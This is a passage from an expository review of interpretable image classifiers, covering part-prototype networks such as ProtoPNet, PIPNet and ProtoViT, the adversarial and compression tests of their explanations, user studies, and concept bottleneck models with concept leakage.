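$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z-p_j\|^2$$

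Here $n$ is the number of training images, $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of image $i$'s own species, and $z$ runs over the positions in that image. The cluster cost falls when at least one patch of the image moves closer to at least one prototype of its species. The separation cost falls when the distance between the image's patches and the nearest prototype of any other species grows. The two terms resemble the pull and push of Mustafa and colleagues' Prototype Conformity Loss, but they act on single patches, so most of the image need not resemble any prototype.

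The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images of its species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \|z-p_j\|$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains every patch of every training image of that species. Before projection, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. Afterwards, it has an exact source in a photograph.

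Moving the prototypes could change the predicted labels. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct label stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. But their bound is loose. With ten prototypes per species, the gap must be more than 13.9 however little the prototypes move, so the accuracy measured after projection is more reassuring than the theorem.

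The third stage trains only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a robin because it doesn't look like a thrush".

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on cropped bird photographs with six different feature extractors, and its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Depending on the extractor, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same extractor with an ordinary last layer. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, close to the best classifiers of the time.

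### A head on the stomach

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful has to be tested. Chen and colleagues mostly relied on examples, such as a prototype whose nearest patches in the whole collection were all heads of black-footed albatrosses.

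Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that users can understand ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They found cases where the network scored patches as similar but they looked different to people, and cases of the reverse.

One experiment was designed to find patches that match a prototype for the network but not for a person. It started with a correctly classified bird and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head. A 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 then raised the prototype's similarity at another place, such as the stomach, and lowered it at the original place, changing only the relevant patches. In the reported examples, the altered photograph looked the same to a person and kept its correct label, but the network matched the stored head to the bird's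 stomach with a very high score.

To measure how often this works, they attacked 200 correctly classified test images. For every image, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place, and counted the attack as successful if any of the five moved. They repeated the test on networks with adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Feature extractor | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images with a moved prototype |
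|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

The two zeros are evidence against the claim that good prototypes cause robustness. ProtoPNet's training explicitly pulls patches towards the right prototypes and away from the wrong ones, yet ten steps of PGD still made the model misclassify every test image.

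Adversarial training reduced the share of images with a moved prototype by about two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 20 points. A stronger attack might move more prototypes than these figures show, but the figures count an image if any of five prototypes moves, so the rate for a single prototype is lower. Hoffmann and colleagues did not adversarially train an ordinary classifier on the same birds, so the table cannot show whether prototypes made the training more or less effective.

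### When compression counts as plumage

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested for the opposite failure, in which patches look alike to a person but not to the network. They saved all the training images of 100 randomly chosen species, out of 200, as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint blocky traces. Such a difference in compression could arise by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources.

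The trained networks did well on test images with the same pattern of compression and badly on the originals. The table gives their accuracies in percent, along with those of networks trained on images compressed at random across every species, so that compression gave no clue to the species.

| Feature extractor | Half the species compressed: matching test images | Half the species compressed: original test images | Random compression: matching test images | Random compression: original test images |
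|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Images of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both test sets, so the whole drop comes from the other 100. If each group supplies about half of the test images, ResNet-18's accuracy on the affected species fell by about 70 points, about twice the overall drop. The compression traces had become one of the main signs of those species, which also explains why accuracy on the matching test images was higher than the 75.8% that ResNet-18 reached with normal training.

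Any neural network might learn such a shortcut, but ProtoPNet's explanations also hide it. For a compressed test image, ProtoPNet showed a patch of the bird beside a similar-looking stored patch, so the match seemed to be based on plumage. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the same prototype's similarity score dropped sharply and other prototypes replaced it at the top of the list. Random compression made the scores much steadier but did not entirely remove the problem, and it helps only against shortcuts that the developers have thought of.

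### Later designs

One response was to explain the similarity itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype of a trained ProtoPNet, so that a user can learn which visual properties make a patch count as similar. Other researchers changed the network. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet with two of these later designs:

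- **ProtoPool** lets species share prototypes, so it needs only about a tenth as many. Its score for a prototype is the highest similarity in the image minus the average similarity, which gives little credit to a prototype that matches everywhere.
- **PIPNet** has no stored lists of numbers and needs no projection. Each feature in the grid acts as a prototype, and a softmax encourages each position to belong to just one of them. During training, the network sees two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Its last layer allows no negative weights.

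PIPNet's training addresses the compression problem most directly, since it rewards the network for ignoring changes in an image's colour and quality.

To test the stability of matches, Schlinge and colleagues made several mild changes to the images at once: higher brightness, contrast and saturation, a shift in hue, noise, JPEG compression and blur. They measured how far each prototype's best match moved on the grid and how much its score changed. PIPNet was the most stable, which they said was expected because its training includes similar changes. Like Su and colleagues' test with random noise, this test provides little evidence about attacks.

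Schlinge and colleagues tested completeness, meaning whether the highlighted region contains everything that affects the score. ProtoPNet draws its rectangle as if each grid position depended only on the matching region of the photograph, but the features at one position can also depend on pixels further away. The researchers therefore used a method that traces the score back through the layers to individual pixels. They added noise everywhere outside the highlighted region and checked whether the match changed, which it should not do if the highlight is complete.

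PIPNet came closest to passing, followed by ProtoPNet and then ProtoPool. In ProtoPNet, noise outside the highlight could move the match elsewhere, so the highlight had left out pixels that affected the match. The ranking may partly reflect how sensitive each network is to noise in general. A comparison with the same amount of noise inside the highlight would separate that sensitivity from the effect of pixels the highlight left out.

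Compactness is easier to measure. The table gives results for the bird photographs, averaged over four training runs. A prototype "responds" to an image if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity for that image.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in use | Prototypes responding to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 |
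| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0 | 858 | 68 |

Most of the 1,348 matches have no effect on the chosen species, so an explanation that shows only five of them leaves out less than it seems to. About 99.3% of the weights in ProtoPNet's last layer are practically zero, which leaves an average of about 14 prototypes per species, as in PIPNet. By that measure, ProtoPNet's explanations are no longer than PIPNet's, although some of ProtoPNet's weights are negative and therefore harder to interpret.

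Chen and colleagues noticed that prototypes whose nearest patches come from several species usually show background, and proposed pruning such prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues found that this pruning removed few prototypes and hardly changed how much of the background the remaining ones covered.

They also checked which parts of the bird each prototype matched across the whole test set. In all three networks, the same prototype tended to match several different parts, though PIPNet did slightly better than the other two. This happened without an attack or unusual compression, so it is stronger evidence against a simple reading of "this looks like that" than either of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

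These versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate than the originals, and PIPNet was 8 points less accurate. PIPNet also had a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28. Better-trained versions might have more consistent prototypes. None of these measurements involves people, and user studies separately test whether the explanations help.

### Adversarial training on bird sounds

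Adversarial training made ProtoPNet's matches harder to move but much less accurate on photographs. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found no such loss of accuracy for AudioProtoPNet, a version that works with sound. It classifies *spectrograms*, pictures of a recording with time along one axis and pitch along the other. It has 20 prototypes for each species, each of them part of a spectrogram.

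The task includes a large distribution shift. The training data are mostly clear recordings of a single bird, made by someone pointing a microphone at it. The test recordings come from microphones left outdoors, which pick up wind, background noise and several birds calling at once.

Heinrich and colleagues trained AudioProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier with the same feature extractor, ConvNeXt. They used a form of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights, and generated the attacked spectrograms either to increase the classification error or to change the features as much as possible. Training with the first kind gave better results overall, so the figures below are for that version.

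They scored each classifier on how well it ranks clips that contain a species above clips that do not, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. On unaltered recordings from seven test collections, both classifiers averaged 0.38 with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised the average to 0.41 for the ordinary classifier and 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. The largest gain was on noisy recordings from the Amazon, where AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Its score on recordings from Hawaii stayed at 0.25.

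So the prototypes alone did not help with the distribution shift, but adversarial training helped both classifiers. The difference between 0.41 and 0.42 is too small to credit to the prototypes, especially since each figure comes from a single selected training run.

The results under attack are similar. Heinrich and colleagues report robustness on an exponential scale, which converts to the approximate share of the clean score that a classifier keeps. Under a PGD attack on the labels with a budget of 0.01, AudioProtoPNet kept about 22% with ordinary training and 35% with adversarial training, compared with about 20% and 30% for the ordinary classifier. This budget applies to standardised spectrogram values, so it is not comparable with the budgets for photographs. With a budget of 0.05 or more, all versions did very badly.

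AudioProtoPNet had a clearer advantage when the attack aimed to disrupt the features instead of the labels. After adversarial training, AudioProtoPNet kept about 63% of its clean score at a perturbation budget of 0.05, and the ordinary classifier kept about 43%. Without it, both kept about a fifth. The prototypes may therefore make adversarial training more effective, but the attack took only ten steps from one starting point, and a stronger attack could narrow the gap.

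To test the prototypes themselves, Heinrich and colleagues picked one at random and tried to make some part of a spectrogram match it. With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced the distance to that prototype by about 23% after ordinary training but only 6% after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore makes a false match harder to produce, but this test doesn't show whether an attacker could still move a genuine match to the wrong place, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with the bird's head.

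The effect on clean accuracy differs between the two studies, probably because of their test data. The bird photographs in Hoffmann and colleagues' test set resemble the training photographs, so a network that learns to ignore fine details separating the species loses accuracy. In the outdoor recordings, many of the fine details from the training recordings are missing or masked by noise, so ignoring them may help. The training methods also differ, and Heinrich and colleagues chose their attack budget based on its results on a separate set of outdoor recordings, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

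## A bird classifier that works with car pictures as prototypes

After projection, every prototype in a part-prototype bird classifier comes from a patch of a real photograph of the right species. This origin seems to give the prototype its meaning. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much it matters by replacing a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. After some adjustment, their best model still recognised birds almost as well as before.

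### Swapping the stored patches

The experiment used ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a *vision transformer*. This kind of feature extractor divides a photograph into small patches and computes a list of features for each one, drawing on information from the other patches. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four such lists. The network looks for the patches $z^1, \dots, z^4$ that best match prototype $p_j$ and adds up the cosines of the angles between them:

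$$s_j = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{p_j^k \cdot z^k}{\|p_j^k\|\,\|z^k\|}$$

A score of 4 means all four pairs point in exactly the same direction. As in ProtoPNet, the last layer takes a weighted sum of these scores for each species.

Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011 with three different transformers as the *backbone*, or feature extractor. They then replaced the prototypes with patches from Stanford Cars, a standard collection of car photographs. As a control, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 other bird species. The control shows how much accuracy the model loses from replacing the prototypes even when the new pictures also show birds.

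They made each replacement in two ways. In the plain swap, they assigned the new pictures to the 200 species at random, then replaced each prototype with the patch closest to it from the pictures assigned to its species. In the adjusted version, they replaced each prototype with the closest patch from any of the new pictures, then trained the model for ten more epochs. The table gives the percentage of bird test images that each model labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

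| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unseen birds, plain swap | Unseen birds, adjusted | Cars, plain swap | Cars, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

Swapping the prototypes without adjustment lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average with car patches and by 4.6 points with unseen birds, so the choice of pictures makes some difference. Adjustment recovered most of the loss. With the CaiT backbone, car prototypes did as well as prototypes from unseen birds, both about 1.5 points below the original model. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network, lost 6.7 points with cars, so the result depends on the backbone.

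### How a car door can identify a bird

The last layer needs similarity scores that differ between species, and a prototype can provide them without resembling any bird. For example, with invented numbers, the features of one species might point in the direction (3, 1) and those of another in the direction (1, 3). A car door with features (1, 0) then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first species and 0.32 with the second, so the last layer can separate the two species using this score alone.

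In one of the altered models, the strongest evidence that a bird was a Least Auklet was its eye's match with a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matched black wings with black car doors, and blue birds matched blue car parts. These pairs have something in common, usually colour, but Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into them. Someone who expects a resemblance will often find one, even if the network responded to something else.

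The car prototypes are faithful in the narrow sense that the network compares the bird with those stored features and the result affects the label. But a person looking at the displayed picture learns almost nothing about why the bird is an auklet. An explanation can therefore be part of the computation, as Chen and colleagues intended for ProtoPNet, and still fail to match human concepts.

### Does it matter if someone has to tamper with the model?

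The experiment shows that we cannot judge from accuracy whether prototypes are meaningful, although researchers often report good accuracy alongside a few attractive examples. It doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, and they gave the highest accuracy with every backbone. Nobody would store car patches in a bird classifier by accident, and a user would notice them at once. This limits what the experiment proves, but patches from the unseen birds would be much harder to notice, since a small patch of feathers looks plausible whichever species it came from.

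Similar mismatches occur without tampering. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained a part-prototype network called TesNet to tell apart seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. With only one prototype per group, it reached about 88% accuracy, but the prototypes looked very little like the image regions they matched. The paper's explanation also fits the car experiment. An image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it is far from all of them.

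This swap does not work on some designs, such as PIPNet (also written PIP-Net). Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that their method cannot replace PIPNet's prototypes, because the model has no projection stage and the training patches it shows to users only illustrate the prototypes. This protection is narrow, since the illustrations play no part in the prediction and anyone could change them without affecting the label. In a separate experiment, Baniecki and Biecek also hid manipulated behaviour behind normal-looking explanations in PIPNet models for medical images.

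### Recognising unfamiliar images

PIPNet's designers also claimed that it can detect images unlike any in its training data. Since its last layer has no negative weights, an image containing none of the model's prototypes should score close to zero for every class. The classifier can then leave the image unlabelled.

Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the published results. They trained PIPNet on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, then tested it on photographs of birds. On average, the networks classified about 65% of the birds as familiar, even with more favourable thresholds than the designers had proposed, and they never abstained. One possible reason is PIPNet's softmax, which makes some prototype respond at every grid position, even where the image contains nothing familiar. These tests used only networks trained on medical images, and PIPNet may do better when trained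 on other images.

Distance to the nearest prototype is another possible warning sign. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and measured this distance for images of the other 50 species and for photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 95.8% for house numbers but only 69.1% for the new birds. It therefore worked poorly on the kind of unfamiliar image a bird classifier is likely to be given.

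### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 online studies with 50 participants each to test whether visual explanations help people judge a classifier. Two of the four methods tested were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges part prototypes as a series of yes-or-no questions. The other two, GradCAM and BagNet, use heatmaps. GradCAM highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary network's prediction, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and shows where it came from.

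In the first task, participants saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They did not see species names, so they could not rely on what they knew about birds. The table shows the percentage of predictions they judged correct.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
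| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already assumes. For ProtoPNet, the evidence for such a bias is weak. Participants believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions, and with only 50 participants, that is too close to half to distinguish from random guessing. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show that prototypes made people more trusting. Participants were poor at catching ProtoPNet's mistakes, although they did at least as well with it as with the other three methods.

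In the second task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. When ProtoPNet had classified the bird correctly, participants chose the right option 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 71.2% with GradCAM. When the network had misclassified the bird, participants using GradCAM scored only 26.4%, close to the rate for guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet on misclassified birds in this task.

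Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores. For ProtoPNet, the two correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement, but neither was statistically significant. Their significance levels are consistent with only about ten data points, so the study could easily have missed moderate agreement.

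Participants still valued the explanations. On average across all the studies, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Do people see the resemblance?

Davoodi and colleagues objected that HIVE collected ratings on a fine scale, which people use differently, and showed ProtoPNet's matches as rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network responded to the background. They instead outlined the area of strongest response and asked people to choose between examples. Online workers who had passed a qualification test judged explanations for birds, cars, and the seven groups of animals.

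They compared six part-prototype networks. Besides ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool, these were Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have pieces that can shift position; SPARROW, which has extra penalties meant to make prototypes more distinct; and TesNet, which places the prototypes of a class at right angles to each other in feature space. There were three questions:

- Does the marked part of the prototype picture help to identify the subject?
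- Does the prototype show the same thing as the region it matched?
- Which class did the network choose, judging by its ten strongest prototypes?

The table gives the percentage of prototypes that people found acceptable, the percentage of matches in which they saw a resemblance, and the percentage of the network's choices that they guessed correctly.

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Choice guessed |
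|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

The middle column matters most for "this looks like that". For every network, people saw the claimed resemblance in fewer than half of the matches. This was true even for TesNet, whose individual prototypes they nearly always found acceptable. So even if a prototype clearly shows a beak, the network may not match it to other beaks.

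The percentages may be too low. Participants saw two matches at a time and could choose one, both or neither, but were also told to pick the closer match, so someone who saw a resemblance in both may have selected only the closer one. Even so, the true percentages would have to be much higher for these matches to be reliable.

The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence about the pictures than they seem, because every prototype came with its class number and the instructions told participants to look at those numbers. Participants could often have found the answer by choosing the number that appeared most often near the top of the list, without comparing any pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone would have led the network to a different label. For ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes, the ten strongest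 prototypes preserved only 12% of decisions.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran a smaller test in which people had to rely on the pictures. They showed 15 people the prototypes of ten everyday classes, such as "toaster" and "grand piano", and asked which class each set belonged to. People were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's seemed useful to all of them. Recognising a toaster from ten patches is also much easier than understanding why a network chose one sparrow over another.

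### Showing several patches

Part of the problem may be that a single patch is ambiguous. If a network matches a blue wing with another blue wing, it could be responding to the colour, the shape or the texture. To address this, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed ProtoConcepts in *This Looks Like Those*. The method illustrates each prototype with several training patches so that the user can look for what the patches have in common.

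ProtoConcepts turns the prototype from a point in feature space into a ball with centre $c_j$ and a size set by $r_j$. When added to ProtoPNet, it changes the similarity score to

$$s_j = \max_z\ \min\!\left(\log\frac{\|z-c_j\|^2+1}{\|z-c_j\|^2+\epsilon},\ \log\frac{r_j+1}{r_j+\epsilon}\right)$$

The second term caps the score. Every patch whose squared distance from the centre is at most $r_j$ reaches that cap, so all patches inside the ball match equally well. Any training patch in the ball is therefore an equally valid illustration, and the network needs no projection stage.

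Training has to fill the balls with image patches without letting them grow too large. One term in the loss pulls several prototypes of the right species towards each training image, whereas ProtoPNet pulls only the nearest. Another term penalises large balls. After training, Ma and colleagues remove any prototype whose ball contains no patches. With a VGG-19 feature extractor, about 1,993 of the 2,000 prototypes remained, and accuracy on birds was 77.9%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary ProtoPNet.

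ProtoConcepts takes little extra work and should help when the patches share one obvious property. However, feature distance still determines which patches are grouped together, so the method does not bring the network's measure of similarity any closer to a person's. It can also expose a bad prototype, because a user may invent a reason why one headlight resembles one eye but will find that harder with ten unrelated patches.

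Newer networks try to make prototypes more consistent by starting from large, general-purpose feature extractors. *Tell me why* (2025) reports a user study of one such network. For each prototype, the study used 50 images in which that prototype had influenced the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category that a person would recognise, such as "breast". The study did not examine whether seeing these prototypes helps people judge a prediction.

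In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns a shared vocabulary of 1,024 part concepts without class labels and allows each image location to belong to only one concept. They gave 120 participants a more demanding task, which was to study a prototype and then pick out the matching region from four regions of a new image. Participants were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIPNet and 53% for CFM, which names its concepts with words, compared with 25% for guessing.

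This is better evidence than a rating of how convincing a picture looks, because each answer is right or wrong. It suggests that people can learn something real from prototypes and that better designs help. But DisParQ's designers also ran the study, and participants still chose the wrong region almost a third of the time.

### Prototypes in the clinic

In medicine, more than in other fields, developers argue that users need explanations, but few of them test the explanations they offer. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 gave explanations based on parts or past cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

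Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured whether prototypes improve clinicians' judgements. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated foetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then 65 with the model's estimate, and finally 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans of known age.

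The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it further, to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant. Explanations also had no significant effect on how much the clinicians trusted the model or how closely they followed it, although their confidence in their own answers rose slightly. The study had only ten participants, so it could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

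Results also varied widely between clinicians. Some became more accurate with explanations and others less accurate, and neither age nor experience predicted which. Those who later said the explanations had helped had generally improved. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting every estimate. Even with prototypes, they did not come close to the model's accuracy, and one participant described the explanations as "very confusing".

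## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named human concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose and name the concepts before training, whereas ProtoPNet's users have to work out from pictures what a part prototype stands for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict labelled concepts, such as "black wing", and then predict the class from those concept scores alone. The idea is older, but earlier versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks.

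### Correcting a concept

The first part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into one score per concept. The second part, $f$, turns the scores into a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. To convert an ordinary network, developers resize one of its layers to have one output per concept and add a loss term that penalizes wrong concept scores. Only the training images need concept labels.

The following example uses invented numbers for two species of blackbird.

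| Concept | Predicted score | Weight for "red-winged blackbird" | Weight for "Brewer's blackbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow eye | 0.6 | −1 | 2 |

The red-winged blackbird scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1 and the Brewer's blackbird scores 0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the model picks Brewer's with a probability of about 65%. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a red patch that the network missed and raises its value from 0.2 to 1. The scores become 4.3 and 0.1, and the model picks the red-winged blackbird with a probability of about 99%. The birdwatcher only had to recognise a red patch, which is easier than naming the species.

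Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the scores that a finished $g$ produces. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

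In the experiments, concept models identified the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011 using 112 yes-or-no concepts, and graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in a set of 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. On the X-rays, they were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, and correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours.

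The corrections in these tests came from the dataset's labels, not from people. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a correction supplied what is typical of the true species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different. They acknowledge that this makes the bird results optimistic. A correction also fixes only one prediction, so the network will probably make the same mistake on the next similar photograph.

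### Birds on the wrong background

To test whether concepts help under distribution shift, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. For training, they assigned each species its own kind of place at random. For testing, they shuffled the places, so a species that had always appeared in front of a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop. The table gives error rates in percent. Models tested on the original photographs were also trained on them, and the rest were trained on the pasted images.

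| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 62.7 | – |
| Joint concept model | 19.9 | 48.2 | 6.9 |
| Sequential concept model | 24.3 | 49.6 | 7.2 |
| Independent concept model | 24.0 | 48.2 | 7.2 |

Although the concept models were less accurate than the ordinary network on the original photographs, their error rates were 13 to 15 points lower on shuffled backgrounds. This is because many species share each concept. Black wings appeared against many kinds of background during training, so the background predicted wing colour poorly, even though it predicted the species perfectly.

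This is evidence that human concepts can help with a distribution shift, but the advantage depends on the test's design. Because the places were random, no concept had a typical background. In ordinary photographs, birds with webbed feet usually have water behind them, and a network could learn to predict webbed feet from the water. Koh and colleagues call their test a "toy experiment" and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

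The concept models still mislabelled about half the birds on shuffled backgrounds. It is also unclear whether the bottleneck itself helped, because the concept models learned from 112 extra labels per species. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the same concepts as a side task, without using those predictions to choose the species. It had the lowest error on the original birds, at 16.2%, but they did not report its error on shuffled backgrounds.

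Concepts can introduce misleading clues as well as remove them. To avoid the cost of labelling, some developers use a large general-purpose model to generate the concepts, which may include some that only happen to accompany a class. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra describe a method that removes such concepts based on user feedback and then retrains the model. They report higher accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately in each of four datasets.

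### What a concept score can hide

A concept score may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call *concept leakage*. For example, crows and ravens both have black wings, but a network could give crows a "black wing" score of 0.85 and ravens 0.95. A person would read both scores as "yes, black wings", while the last layer could use the difference to tell the species apart. If the person then corrected both scores to 1, the difference would vanish and the network might predict the wrong species.

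Koh and colleagues saw something like this in their X-ray experiments. When they gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The second part of the network had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributes leakage to these graded scores, which most concept models use instead of a plain yes or no. It reports that several remedies do not fully solve the problem, including training the concept part without using the final task. Leakage can therefore occur even when training does not reward the network for passing extra information through the scores.

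This happens because the usual concept loss requires a score to contain the concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a "minimal" version that also requires the network's internal representation of a concept to be predictable from the concept's true value. Any extra information in the representation would make that prediction worse.

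A concept score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used methods that trace a network's output back to the input image, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. These tracing methods are imperfect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a "wing colour" score comes from the wing.

### Corrections on noisy images

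Some later designs deliberately allow leakage, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to tell the classes apart. A *concept embedding model* computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them, weighting each by the predicted probability that the concept is present or absent. When a person corrects a concept, the model uses only the list for the corrected value, but that list still depends on the image.

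The extra information can improve accuracy considerably. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on the birds with a random quarter of the usual 112 concepts. A plain concept bottleneck model labelled 56.5% of birds correctly, and a concept embedding model labelled 74.4% correctly. With all 112 concepts, the figures were 71.0% and 76.7%.

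They then tested whether corrections still help when the images have changed. They added random specks to test photographs, affecting at most about a tenth of each image, and replaced the predicted concepts with true ones, a few at a time. A clean photograph and its noisy copy have the same true concepts, so if the label depends only on the named concepts, the noise should make no difference once every concept is correct. The plain model reached the same accuracy on both. The concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images, so something besides the named concepts was reaching the last layer. This extra information helps on familiar images but does harm on unfamiliar ones, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call *leakage poisoning*.

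Once a person has corrected every concept, the plain model's label depends entirely on what that person identified and no longer on the image, so its recovery is not robustness in the usual sense. The method also needs someone who can still recognise the concepts despite the noise.

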